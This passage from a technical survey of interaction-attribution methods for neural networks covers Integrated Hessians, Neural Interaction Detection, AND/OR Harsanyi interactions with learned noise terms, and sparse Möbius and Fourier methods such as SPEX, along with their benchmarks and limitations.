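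$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The formula comes from applying Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives the importance of input i. That importance is a differentiable function of the input, so a second pass can attribute it to input j. The user supplies the network, one input and a baseline, and gets a symmetric table of values that sum to f(x) − f(x′). The diagonal entries Γᵢᵢ contain an extra first-derivative term, and Janizek and colleagues interpret them as main effects, the contribution each variable makes apart from its interactions.

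That interpretation needs care. Take f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Neither variable changes the output alone, so masking credits the whole output of 1 to the pair. Integrated Hessians puts 1/4 in each of the four cells of the table, so the pair gets half in total and each variable gets a "main effect" of 1/4, even though the function has no main effects. Cutoffs for the two kinds of measure are therefore not interchangeable, even for a function this simple.

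Many networks also use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network. They cite a proof that this barely changes the outputs or the first-order attributions. The proof does not establish how much the interactions depend on the smoothing, which matters because the interactions come entirely from the curvature that the smoothing adds.

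Janizek and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over points on the path. They usually needed fewer than 300 points, and often around 50. For text, they compute interactions between embedding coordinates and add them up for each pair of words. The method works on any architecture with usable derivatives, and it scales well. By comparison, they estimated that even a rough sampling of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours with 500 input variables and 1,000 examples.

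Integrated Hessians doesn't measure interactions among more than two features. Applying Integrated Gradients a third time could give triples, but Janizek and colleagues don't pursue this. In the network that fails to carry negation across "very", the method would therefore have to assign the +3.0 for the full phrase to pairs and single words.

### Reading the weights

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) presents Neural Interaction Detection, a method that uses the weight matrices of a trained feedforward network to produce one ranking of feature sets for the whole model. It does not explain individual predictions. "Statistical" in the title means non-additive, and the method gives no error rate for its scores.

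Tsang and colleagues also define an interaction more broadly than a nonzero dividend. A set of variables interacts if the function can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the set. A three-way interaction can therefore exist only if all three of its pairs also interact. For x₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zero, the triple's dividend is the whole product and every pair's dividend is zero, whereas they would count the pairs as real but redundant interactions.

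Their starting point is that inputs can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit, since the last step of the network is a weighted sum, and sums create no interactions. The method looks only at the first hidden layer. For unit r and a set S of features, the strength is

$$\omega_r(S) = z_r \cdot \min_{i \in S} |W_{r,i}|$$

where W holds the weights from the inputs to the first layer, and z_r is the unit's influence on the output. To get z, multiply together the absolute values of all the later weight matrices. If a unit has weights of 3, 2 and 0.1 on three features and an influence of 0.5, the first two features score 1.0 as a pair, and all three score 0.05 as a triple. Tsang and colleagues chose the minimum after comparing six kinds of average on synthetic functions, because it recovered the most true interactions before the first false one.

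To rank sets of features of every size, the algorithm sorts the features at each unit by the size of their weights. It then scores the top two, the top three and so on up to all of them, and adds up each set's scores across units. A network with 30 inputs and 140 first-layer units yields at most 4,060 candidates, out of more than a billion possible sets. Tsang and colleagues then add the top-ranked sets to a simpler additive model until its accuracy stops improving.

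The method is fast but can overstate interactions, because multiplying absolute values discards signs. This makes z an upper bound on a unit's influence, and two units that cancel each other both count in full. Tsang and colleagues give an example in which two ReLU units with opposite weights add up to a plain linear function. They argue that exact cancellation is very unlikely in a trained network. That is reasonable, but partial cancellation would also inflate the score. Janizek and colleagues observe that two networks can compute the same function with quite different first layers, and the method can then rank their interactions differently. They add that it can't handle convolutions or self-attention, which rules out most current image and language models.

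Tsang and colleagues report two other weaknesses. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairwise interactions, the method often reports a single three-way interaction. Correlated features can also cause it to report false interactions or miss real ones. On a letter-recognition dataset with 16 features, its top-ranked interaction included all 16. Adding this interaction to the additive model recovered the full network's accuracy, which was almost inevitable because a term that contains every feature can represent any function of them.

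*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (2020) uses topology, the mathematics of how the parts of a structure connect, to detect interactions.

### Signed or absolute, one input or many

Researchers can sort sets by the signed value a measure gives them or by its absolute value. In the three-word example, sorting by signed value, highest first, puts "good" at the top and "not good" at the bottom, below "not very", which has a value of zero. Sorting by absolute value puts "not good" first. Absolute value is the right basis for separating salient effects from negligible ones, because an effect of −2.8 changes the output as much as an effect of +2.8. Explaining the log odds of "negative" instead of "positive" also reverses every sign but leaves the absolute values unchanged.

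The sign is still needed to interpret the result. In a review that says "I have never forgot this movie", Tsai and colleagues found an interaction of +0.818 between "never" and "forgot", though each word had a negative value by itself. "Only" and "good" were each positive but had an interaction of −0.375. A positive interaction can also mean that two negative words overlap, so it isn't necessarily evidence of praise. Janizek and colleagues gave DistilBERT the phrase "a bad movie" and then added "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" one at a time. Its confidence that the phrase was negative rose only from 0.9981 to 0.9984. Since the first adjective had already brought the confidence close to its maximum, each further one had less effect, and the adjectives had positive interactions with one another.

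Averaging over a dataset raises a similar problem with signs. Suppose the output contains the term 10x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term's positive and negative values cancel, so its average is 0, although its average absolute value is about 6.4. Janizek and colleagues therefore average the absolute values when they rank interactions over a dataset.

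Averaging can still rank an interaction low if it is large but rare. A pair with an effect of 5 on one input in a hundred and none on the rest averages 0.05, so it ranks below a pair with a steady effect of 0.1. Averaging also requires variables that mean the same thing in every input. The columns of a table or the seat of a motorbike do, but the third word of a sentence does not.

Averaging an interaction across samples can hide how it varies between patients. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 samples to predict how strongly leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The model had a strong negative interaction between two of the drugs, Venetoclax and Artemisinin. Plotting it patient by patient showed that the interaction was more negative in patients whose cells had higher activity in a group of cancer-related genes. For a doctor choosing a combination, that variation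 is probably more useful to know than the average.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true interactions in a film review, so researchers test interaction measures on synthetic data. They choose a function, generate inputs and outputs from it, train a network on them, and check whether the measure ranks the function's interactions above all others. A good score requires both that the network learned the function and that the measure correctly ranked the interactions the network learned, so researchers can't tell from a bad score whether the network or the measure failed.

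Tsang and colleagues tested on ten functions of ten variables, with 30,000 data points for each. The functions mix products, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric terms. They scored each ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one, so guessing scores 0.5. They ran their own method and the closest competing method ten times on each function and dropped the best and worst runs.

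| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical lasso (a sparse linear model with product terms) | 0.698 |
| Two-way ANOVA (tests of product terms in a linear model) | 0.721 |
| RuleFit (built from decision rules) | 0.764 |
| Additive Groves (tree models with and without the interaction) | 0.87 |
| Neural Interaction Detection, plain network | 0.92 |
| Neural Interaction Detection, with separate main effects | 0.92 |

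Neural Interaction Detection's lead over Additive Groves comes largely from one function, on which it scored 1.00 and Additive Groves scored 0.67. Without that function, the averages are 0.90 for Additive Groves and 0.91 for the version of Neural Interaction Detection with separate main effects. This version adds a small network for each variable to capture effects that involve no interaction. The addition improves results on some functions but worsens them on another, which contains the square root of x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀². Three separate curves approximate this term well, so the small networks learned it as three main effects. The AUC on that function was 0.70, compared with 0.98 for the plain network. In a larger test with 1,000 variables and 950 true pairs, the method scored 0.984.

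Speed is the clearer advantage of Tsang and colleagues' method. For higher-order interactions, it found true interactions about as reliably as Additive Groves did and ran orders of magnitude faster.

Janizek and colleagues tested rankings on single inputs as well as over the dataset. They built two functions of five independent variables. One was a sum of ten products with coefficients ranging in size from 10 to 1, and the other was a similar sum of minimums and maximums. The networks they trained explained over 99% of the variance. The scores are rank correlations with the true interactions, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

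| Measure | Products, dataset | Products, one input | Min/max, dataset | Min/max, one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Second derivative at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | n/a | 0.878 | n/a |

The second derivative ranks the products perfectly over the dataset but no better than chance on a single input. For 10x₁x₂, it is 10 everywhere, so it recovers the coefficient. But the term's contribution to one prediction is 10 times the product of x₁ and x₂, which may be tiny or negative. A measure that describes a model very well can therefore fail to explain one of its outputs.

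The low single-input scores for minimums and maximums may not be as bad as they look. The maximum of x₁ and x₂ equals half their sum plus half the distance between them, and only the distance is an interaction. If the benchmark counts the whole term as the true interaction, as its description suggests, a measure that correctly separates out the main effects scores lower for doing so. Either way, a near-perfect score on products is little evidence of how well a measure handles other kinds of interaction.

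Janizek and colleagues also ran a removal test. They generated outputs from 20 random pairs among ten variables, replaced the top-ranked interactions in the outputs with noise, retrained the network, and measured how fast its error grew. Error grows faster under a better ranking because the important interactions are replaced sooner. Integrated Hessians beat every existing method on all five types of interaction they tried, except for a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which did just as well but took much longer to compute. The appendix reports this exception, but the main text says that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method.

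As a check on the worry about random weights, they also compared the interactions from the trained network with those from an untrained network and from a network trained on shuffled outputs. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases, so the ranking depends on what the network learned.

Apart from the one with 1,000 variables, these tests all use small networks and made-up functions of a few independent variables. None checks a ranking of word or image-patch interactions in a large model, where the true ranking is unknown and the variables are far from independent.

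### What researchers use now

Work that counts salient interactions still uses the plain dividend in 2026. Zhang and colleagues use it for images, point clouds and language models, and the 2026 study of prompt sensitivity uses it together with its OR counterpart. The dividend suits counting because it preserves sparsity. If a network's only interaction is a single effect among ten variables, only one dividend of order two or more is nonzero, whereas the Shapley interaction index spreads that effect over all 1,013 sets of two or more of those variables.

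The dividend magnifies small irregularities in the output. A tenth-order dividend adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each output has independent noise of size σ, the dividend has noise of about 32σ. A Banzhaf pair effect computed from the same 1,024 outputs averages the noise down to about σ/8. The averaged indices are therefore safer for ranking pairs in a network with many small high-order effects, and anyone who counts dividends instead needs some way to remove the noise.

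## Separating AND from OR effects and removing noise

A list of raw Harsanyi dividends can look dense even when the network follows a simple rule. Suppose the input variables are ten patches of sky, and the output is 1 if at least one patch is visible and 0 if all ten are masked. Each patch has a dividend of 1. Each pair has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second patch adds nothing once the first is visible. Each triple has a dividend of +1 to correct for the pairs, and the signs keep alternating up to the full set of ten. All 1,023 nonempty sets have a dividend of size 1, so a cutoff on size would keep all of them or none. Ren and colleagues use the sky in the 2023 paper as an example of dividends that are not sparse. They argue that a person would treat "sky" as one concept, and that the remaining dividends are likely to be sparse once it is removed.

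### OR interactions

An OR interaction describes the sky rule with a single number. The AND dividend starts from the fully masked input and adds variables, while the OR effect starts from the full input and masks them:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L)$$

Here N is the set of all variables, and N∖L is the set of variables that remain visible after masking L. For a single variable, the formula gives the drop in output when that variable alone is masked. For a pair, it gives the drop from masking both, minus the drops from masking each one alone.

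Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, illustrate an OR interaction with a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing". Either word is enough to make the review negative. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the log odds of a positive review are −2 when either or both words are visible and 0 when neither is. Masking one word changes nothing, so both single-word OR effects are 0. Masking both raises the log odds by 2, so the pair has an OR effect of −2. The AND dividends for the same outputs are −2 for each word and +2 for the pair.

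The output on a masked input also equals v(∅) plus the OR effects of all sets with at least one visible variable. Li and Zhang prove that no other formula for OR effects has this property. In the sky example, the full set of ten has an OR effect of 1, and the other 1,022 sets each have an effect of 0.

Using OR effects alone doesn't solve the problem, because a single AND pattern can produce many OR effects. If the output is 1 only when all ten patches are visible, there is one AND effect but 1,023 OR effects of size 1. Negation is also an AND pattern. For "not very good", the absolute AND effects sum to 5.72 and the absolute OR effects sum to 7.32. A network that has learned both kinds of rule will have many effects if either type is used alone, so Li and Zhang use the two together.

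### Splitting the output

Their method divides each output into one part for AND effects to explain and another for OR effects to explain:

1. Run the network on all 2ⁿ masked inputs and record each output v(T).
2. Split each output into 0.5v(T) + γ_T and 0.5v(T) − γ_T, where γ_T is an adjustable number.
3. Compute AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second.
4. Sum the absolute values of all the effects, and adjust the γ values until the sum stops falling.
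5. Keep the effects above a cutoff.

The two parts always add up to v(T), so the effects reproduce every output for any choice of γ. Choosing γ therefore requires another criterion, and with ten variables there are 1,024 values to choose. Li and Zhang choose γ to minimise the sum of the effects' absolute values. They borrow this criterion from the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of coefficients and so tends to set many of them to zero.

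In the "boring and disappointing" example, setting every γ to 0 gives each part half of the output. The AND effects are then −1, −1 and +1, and the pair has an OR effect of −1, so the absolute values total 4. Setting γ to 1 for the three inputs with a visible word makes the AND part zero everywhere and leaves only an OR effect of −2, which reduces the total to 2. No split can give a lower total, because the effects must sum to −2.

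*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly larger example with five on-off variables. The output is the number of these conditions that hold: variables 1, 2 and 3 are all on; 2 and 3 are both on; 3 and 4 are both on; and at least one of 4 and 5 is on. Describing this output with both AND and OR effects takes four effects of size 1. With AND effects only, it takes six, because the last condition becomes +1 for variable 4, +1 for variable 5 and −1 for the pair. Optimizing the objective selects the four-effect version.

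*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) still uses this method, minimising the same sum over the same γ values. The method isn't especially slow for small n. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that computing all the interactions for one language-model input takes 30 to 50 seconds on average.

### How noise grows with order

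Noise can also fill the list with spurious effects, because a dividend accumulates the errors in all the outputs it uses. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, an effect of order m has an error variance of 2^m σ². With σ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the effect's error is 0.02 for a pair and 0.32 for a set of ten.

High-order sets have the largest errors, and the middle orders contain a great many sets. The table below gives the expected number of AND effects that noise alone pushes above 0.1 in absolute value, for ten variables and σ = 0.01. It assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the network has no real interactions.

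| Order | Number of sets | Noise in each effect | Expected number above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 175 | up to 0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.06 | 19 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.08 | 44 |
| 7 | 120 | 0.11 | 45 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.16 | 24 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.23 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |

That makes about 143 false interactions. An error of 0.01 in the log odds changes a probability near one half by only a quarter of a percentage point, too little to notice in the outputs.

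*Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) models noise as a small Gaussian error in each output, and uses the term for variation that AND and OR interactions may not explain well. The term is slightly misleading, because running a fixed network again would not average these errors away. Removing the noise therefore means choosing to ignore some small features of the network's actual behavior.

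### The learned noise term

Li and Zhang make that decision inside the same optimisation. They allow each output to shift by a small amount before the split. In the notation of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, the shift is δ_T, and the two parts become

$$0.5\,(v(T)-\delta_T)+\gamma_T \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\,(v(T)-\delta_T)-\gamma_T$$

The optimiser adjusts δ and γ together to minimise the total absolute effect, and a bound keeps every δ small. Li and Zhang suggest a bound of 5% of the difference between the model's outputs on the unmasked and fully masked inputs, while Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use 1%.

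The 2026 paper on symbolic patterns by Zhang and colleagues puts all of this into one line:

$$\min \sum_{S} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |h(T)-v(T)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } T$$

Here h(T) is v(T) rebuilt from the effects that are active when the variables in T are visible. The tolerance ε is 2% of the average difference between the outputs for full and fully masked inputs, and is also the salience cutoff in the transferability experiments. The problem is the same even though γ and δ no longer appear, because δ is the gap between v(T) and h(T), and the division of h(T) between AND and OR effects determines γ.

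If the full and fully masked outputs in the example behind the table differ by 2, a tolerance of 2% is 0.04, or four standard deviations of the noise. That is wide enough for δ to absorb nearly all of the errors, which can remove the 143 false interactions.

The tolerance can also remove a real pattern. Suppose a network's output is 0.01 higher when an odd number of words is visible and 0.01 lower when the number is even. The resulting AND effects double in size with each word added to the set, reaching 10.24 for ten words. The noise term can remove the whole pattern without changing any output by more than 0.01, so nothing important is lost for predicting the output. A high-order effect can therefore be very large while hardly affecting any output, which makes its size alone weak evidence that it matters.

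### Learning the baseline values

Before Li and Zhang separated AND from OR effects, Ren and colleagues shortened the list of effects in their 2021 paper by adjusting the baselines. Each baseline can move at most a tenth of a standard deviation from its variable's average. Within that range, they minimise the squared matching error plus a multiple of the total absolute effect. The error is zero for any baseline, so the minimisation only reduces the total absolute effect. They call this the safest way to make the explanation more concise.

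Adjusting the baselines is safe for the arithmetic, but it gives the network different masked inputs and so changes its outputs, whereas adjusting γ only reorganises a fixed set of outputs. The search then favours baselines for which the network's behaviour happens to look simple. Limiting the adjustment to a tenth of a standard deviation at least keeps the learned baselines close to plain averages.

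To shorten the list further, Ren and colleagues remove dividends one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal damages the match least. They leave the remaining dividends unchanged. They decided against learning the effects directly because, they write, optimised effects "usually lack sufficient support for their physical meanings".

### Whether the method produces the sparsity

The split, the noise term and the learned baselines all reduce the total absolute effect, and the papers that use them then report that few effects are large. An obvious objection is that the method partly produces this sparsity. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues accept that their objective is "designed to encourage sparsity", and say that the critical question is whether the learned interactions are sparse in practice. A short list of learned effects can't answer that by itself, because the objective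 favours short lists. Their formulation also treats the effects as free variables, which is close to what Ren and colleagues had declined to do. The learned AND effects are still the exact dividends of one part of the output, and the OR effects have the same relation to the other part, but the division into parts is a product of the optimisation.

The best reply to the objection is that raw dividends were already sparse in the 2021 paper, which has no OR effects, no γ and no noise term. Ren and colleagues trained networks of several designs on text, images and tables, and found that most dividends were close to zero. For most networks, they could approximate the outputs on masked inputs with 10 to 100 dividends. A high-order OR rule or a modest amount of noise would have produced many more non-negligible dividends, so the networks can't have had much of either on the inputs tested.

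Two further results from the paper support this. Ren and colleagues trained two networks on functions built from known AND and OR patterns, then compared the top-ranked dividends with the true patterns. The overlap (shared patterns divided by all patterns in either list) was 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index. They also found that adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs altered to mislead them, needed fewer dividends than ordinary networks to account for the same share of the output. Both kinds of network were measured the same way, so the difference must come from the networks.

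The networks were small by current standards, so this evidence doesn't establish that raw dividends are sparse in large language models. Ren and colleagues also tuned the baselines in some of the experiments, so the objective had some influence on those dividends too.

A second reply is that the method has to match the network's outputs. The limit of ε on each masked input prevents the method from minimizing the total effect by setting every effect to zero. Zhang and colleagues also tested keeping only the 100 largest effects and adding a constant to make up for the average of the rest. Across their models, the retained effects explained 99.7% of the variance in the outputs on masked inputs, so the typical error was about 5% of the outputs' spread. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports a close match from the top 3% of effects, which would be about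 60 of the 2,048 for a ten-word input.

A close match from a short list of effects is good evidence that the network's outputs have a simple structure, because arbitrary outputs would not allow one. Ten variables give 1,023 outputs to match once v(∅) is subtracted. If those outputs were random numbers, an exact match would almost certainly need at least 1,023 nonzero effects, whatever the choice of γ. The AND dividends alone give an exact match with 1,023, so splitting the outputs into AND and OR effects would save nothing. A small tolerance lowers the number needed, but 100 effects would still be far too few to match random outputs spread over a range much wider than the tolerance.

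The fit is weaker evidence that the structure consists of interactions. If ten words contributed almost independently, ten single-word effects would explain most of the variance, and the fit would be excellent with hardly any interactions. Measuring how much the interactions contribute would require comparing the fit with that of the best model that uses only single-word effects.

The objection is stronger for which interactions are on the list. Chen and colleagues ran the optimisation twice on the same sentence and the same BERT sentiment model, with different starting values for γ. They kept the 100 largest AND effects and the 100 largest OR effects from each run, and only 21% of the interactions were the same. If the sentence had ten variables, two random lists of 100 would share about 10%. Some of the disagreement may come from the lower part of the lists, where the effects are small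 and their order changes easily. But the top five interactions they show from each run also differ.

They attribute this to local minima with similar totals. The total absolute effect is a convex function of γ, so all its local minima have the same total. The two runs must therefore have stopped early or found different solutions with the same total. For example, suppose two words each add 1 to the output and don't interact. One solution gives each word an effect of 1. Another gives the pair an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1, which add up to 1 when one word is visible and 2 when both are. Both solutions match every output and have a total of 2, so minimizing the total doesn't distinguish two independent words from a pair with two interactions. Li and Zhang usually start γ at zero, which makes the result repeatable, but other lists may fit the network equally well.

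## Finding large interactions in long inputs

Computing every effect exactly for n variables takes 2ⁿ runs of the network. At 1,000 runs per second, 20 variables take about 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. Exact computation is therefore practical only for up to two or three dozen variables, even with a fast model, but a film review can have several hundred words.

Masking only ten or so variables and leaving the rest of the input visible avoids the limit, but each reported effect then includes interactions with the unmasked variables. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, the effect reported for the pair "strong" and "spatial" is the sum of the effects of every set that consists of those two words and any number of unmasked words. An effect attributed to the pair may therefore come from a larger pattern, such as one of five words.

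The alternative is to keep all the variables and look only for the large effects. This works if the effects are sparse, meaning that only a few of the possible sets of variables matter.

### Pooled tests and the sparse Möbius transform

The idea comes from group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed for finding soldiers with syphilis. Doctors mix blood from many soldiers and test the mixture, and a negative result clears all of them. A masked input is like a pooled sample, because its output is the sum of the dividends of all the sets left fully unmasked. Suppose a 1,000-word input has only one nonzero dividend, on a pair of words. There are 499,500 possible pairs, but about 20 runs are enough to find this one. The experimenter masks half of the words, checks whether the output changes, and keeps halving until one member of the pair is left. This takes about ten runs, and finding the other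 member takes about ten more.

Mathematicians call the full list of dividends the Möbius transform of v. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) presents a sparse Möbius transform algorithm that finds the nonzero dividends without computing the rest. The algorithm varies a few blocks of words and computes the dividends of that smaller problem, each of which is a sum of many original dividends. If a sum contains only one nonzero dividend, the algorithm uses a few extra runs to identify which set that dividend belongs to. It then subtracts the dividend from every other sum that includes it, which often leaves another sum with only one unknown, and repeats the process.

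For K nonzero dividends on sets of at most t variables, the number of runs grows as K·t·log n. With K = 100, t = 3 and n = 1,000, this is about 3,000 runs times a constant. The guarantee holds in the limit of large n and assumes that the nonzero dividends fall on random sets. To check whether sparsity is realistic, Kang and colleagues computed every dividend for three models with about 20 variables each: a tree-based model for breast cancer diagnosis and two BERT language models. In each case, a few thousand of the roughly one million dividends reproduced the outputs almost perfectly.

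The 2024 paper includes a version of the algorithm designed to tolerate some noise. However, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), by a largely overlapping team, reports that the algorithm fails in practice because dividends amplify noise.

In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption about random sets. Their algorithm chooses each mask based on earlier results, much like the halving search above. For s nonzero dividends on sets of at most d variables, it needs on the order of s·d·log(n/d) runs, and they prove that no method can do much better. However, the algorithm discards a group of sets when their dividends sum to exactly zero, so it requires that no collection of nonzero dividends cancels out. A trained network rarely gives an exact zero, and they demonstrate the algorithm on digital circuits and metabolic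 networks, where the task is to recover known groups of connected parts.

### Fourier coefficients as interaction scores

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, avoids much of the noise by searching for Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. With N as the set of all variables, the coefficient of a set S is

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(T)$$

This takes the average output when an even number of the variables in S are present, subtracts the average when an odd number are present, and halves the result. In the three-word example, the four outputs with both or neither of "not" and "good" average −0.295, and the four with exactly one average 1.075, so the pair's coefficient is (−0.295 − 1.075)/2 = −0.685.

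Other interaction scores follow from these coefficients. Multiplying F(S) by (−2) to the power |S| gives the Banzhaf interaction index, and the dividend is

$$I(S) = (-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T)$$

For "not good", this is 4 × (−0.685 − 0.015) = −2.8, as before.

Like the Banzhaf index, each coefficient averages over all the outputs, so independent errors mostly cancel. Converting back to dividends multiplies the error in a coefficient by 4 for a pair and by 32 for a set of five. This restores some of the noise, but the amount is tolerable for small sets.

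Fourier coefficients describe AND effects inefficiently. Erginbas and colleagues point out that a single AND of d variables needs 2ᵈ nonzero coefficients. A three-word AND effect of size 1 becomes eight coefficients of size 1/8. A ten-word effect of the same size becomes 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001, which would be very hard to find.

### How SPEX works

With its usual settings and 1,000 input variables, SPEX goes through these steps:

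1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in all 256 possible ways. A variable is present in a combination if an odd number of the chosen masks include it.
2. Make 55 altered copies of these 256 masks. Each copy switches a particular group of variables, so that present ones become masked and masked ones become present.
3. Repeat the whole design with two more draws of random masks, and run the network on everything. That is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, which can all happen in parallel.
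4. Apply a Fourier transform to each block of 256 outputs. This gives 256 totals, and every coefficient of the full network contributes to exactly one of them.
5. Where one large coefficient dominates a total, work out which set of variables it belongs to.
6. Subtract that coefficient from the totals that contain it, and search again.

Step 5 uses a decoding method from communications. Switching a group of variables reverses a coefficient's sign if the group contains an odd number of the variables in that coefficient's set. For example, switching "acting" and "never" reverses the sign of the coefficient for "never fails", while switching "never" and "fails" leaves it unchanged. The 55 copies give 55 signs, which together identify the set.

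To make these signs easy to decode, Kang and colleagues take the groups from a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. A receiver uses failed parity checks to find the few bits of a message that arrived wrong, and SPEX runs the same algorithm to find the few variables that belong to the set. Decoding succeeds if the number of variables in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t, which they fix at 5. This value also roughly limits the order of the interactions SPEX can find. A refinement is to try several likely sign patterns when some signs are unclear.

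### The cost for a thousand variables

The SPEX paper states that the method's computation scales as about s·d·n, ignoring logarithms, for n input variables and s interactions of order at most d. Methods that list every candidate set, such as Faith-Shap, scale as nᵈ. For n = 1,000 and d = 3, nᵈ is one billion, although the exact number of sets with at most three variables is about 167 million. If 100 interactions matter, s·d·n is 300,000, over 3,000 times smaller than nᵈ. The paper's appendix gives the scaling as s·d·n·log n, which reduces the advantage to a factor of a few hundred.

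These figures count computing steps, not model runs, and the formulas omit constants, so the ratios are only rough. A regression on all 167 million sets could use the same 43,008 model runs as SPEX, but it would have to consider every set as a possible term. For small problems, listing every set is simpler. With 100 variables and interactions limited to pairs, there are 5,051 sets, and Kang and colleagues recommend an ordinary sparse regression on Fourier terms in such cases.

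### SPEX on reviews, questions and images

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP. HotpotQA answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. A DistilBERT model scored the reviews and a small Llama model answered the questions. The variables were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences.

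The measure of fidelity was R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the explanation predicts, on 10,000 new random masks per input. The single-variable methods were LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values. The interaction methods were Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor, each computed up to the highest order that would run.

| Data | Variables | SPEX model runs | SPEX R² | Best single-variable R² | Best other interaction R² |
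|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | about 22,000 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
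| DROP | 512–1,023 | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |

SPEX clearly improves on single-variable explanations, and on long inputs it was the only interaction method that could run. On shorter inputs it roughly matches other interaction methods, though on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences it does worse than third-order Faith-Banzhaf.

The top row is less impressive than it looks, because an input with 14 variables has only 16,384 possible masks and computing everything exactly would take less computation than SPEX. The small number of masks also makes the HotpotQA row for 8 to 15 sentences more informative. SPEX's runs covered most of the possible masks there, but it still missed 13% of the variance. This is probably because the roughly 108 coefficients SPEX found per question cannot capture all of the model's behaviour, rather than mainly because of a shortage of data.

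HotpotQA annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer, so explanations can also be compared with human judgement. SPEX's top ten interactions recovered more of the marked sentences than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf, with fewer runs. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

In a case study, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

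The team later tested this by rewording the prompt. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, while replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is better evidence than a fidelity score, because it tests the explanation on real sentences instead of masked ones. But it doesn't show that all four words are necessary, because replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have been enough. A stricter test would also replace each pair and triple of words.

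In the image example, a vision-language model had captioned a picture "A dog playing with a basketball." The picture was divided into 48 patches, and masked patches were blurred. Patches of the dog had positive interactions with patches of the ball, so together they supported the caption more than the sum of their separate contributions. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions because they supplied some of the same evidence.

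### ProxySPEX

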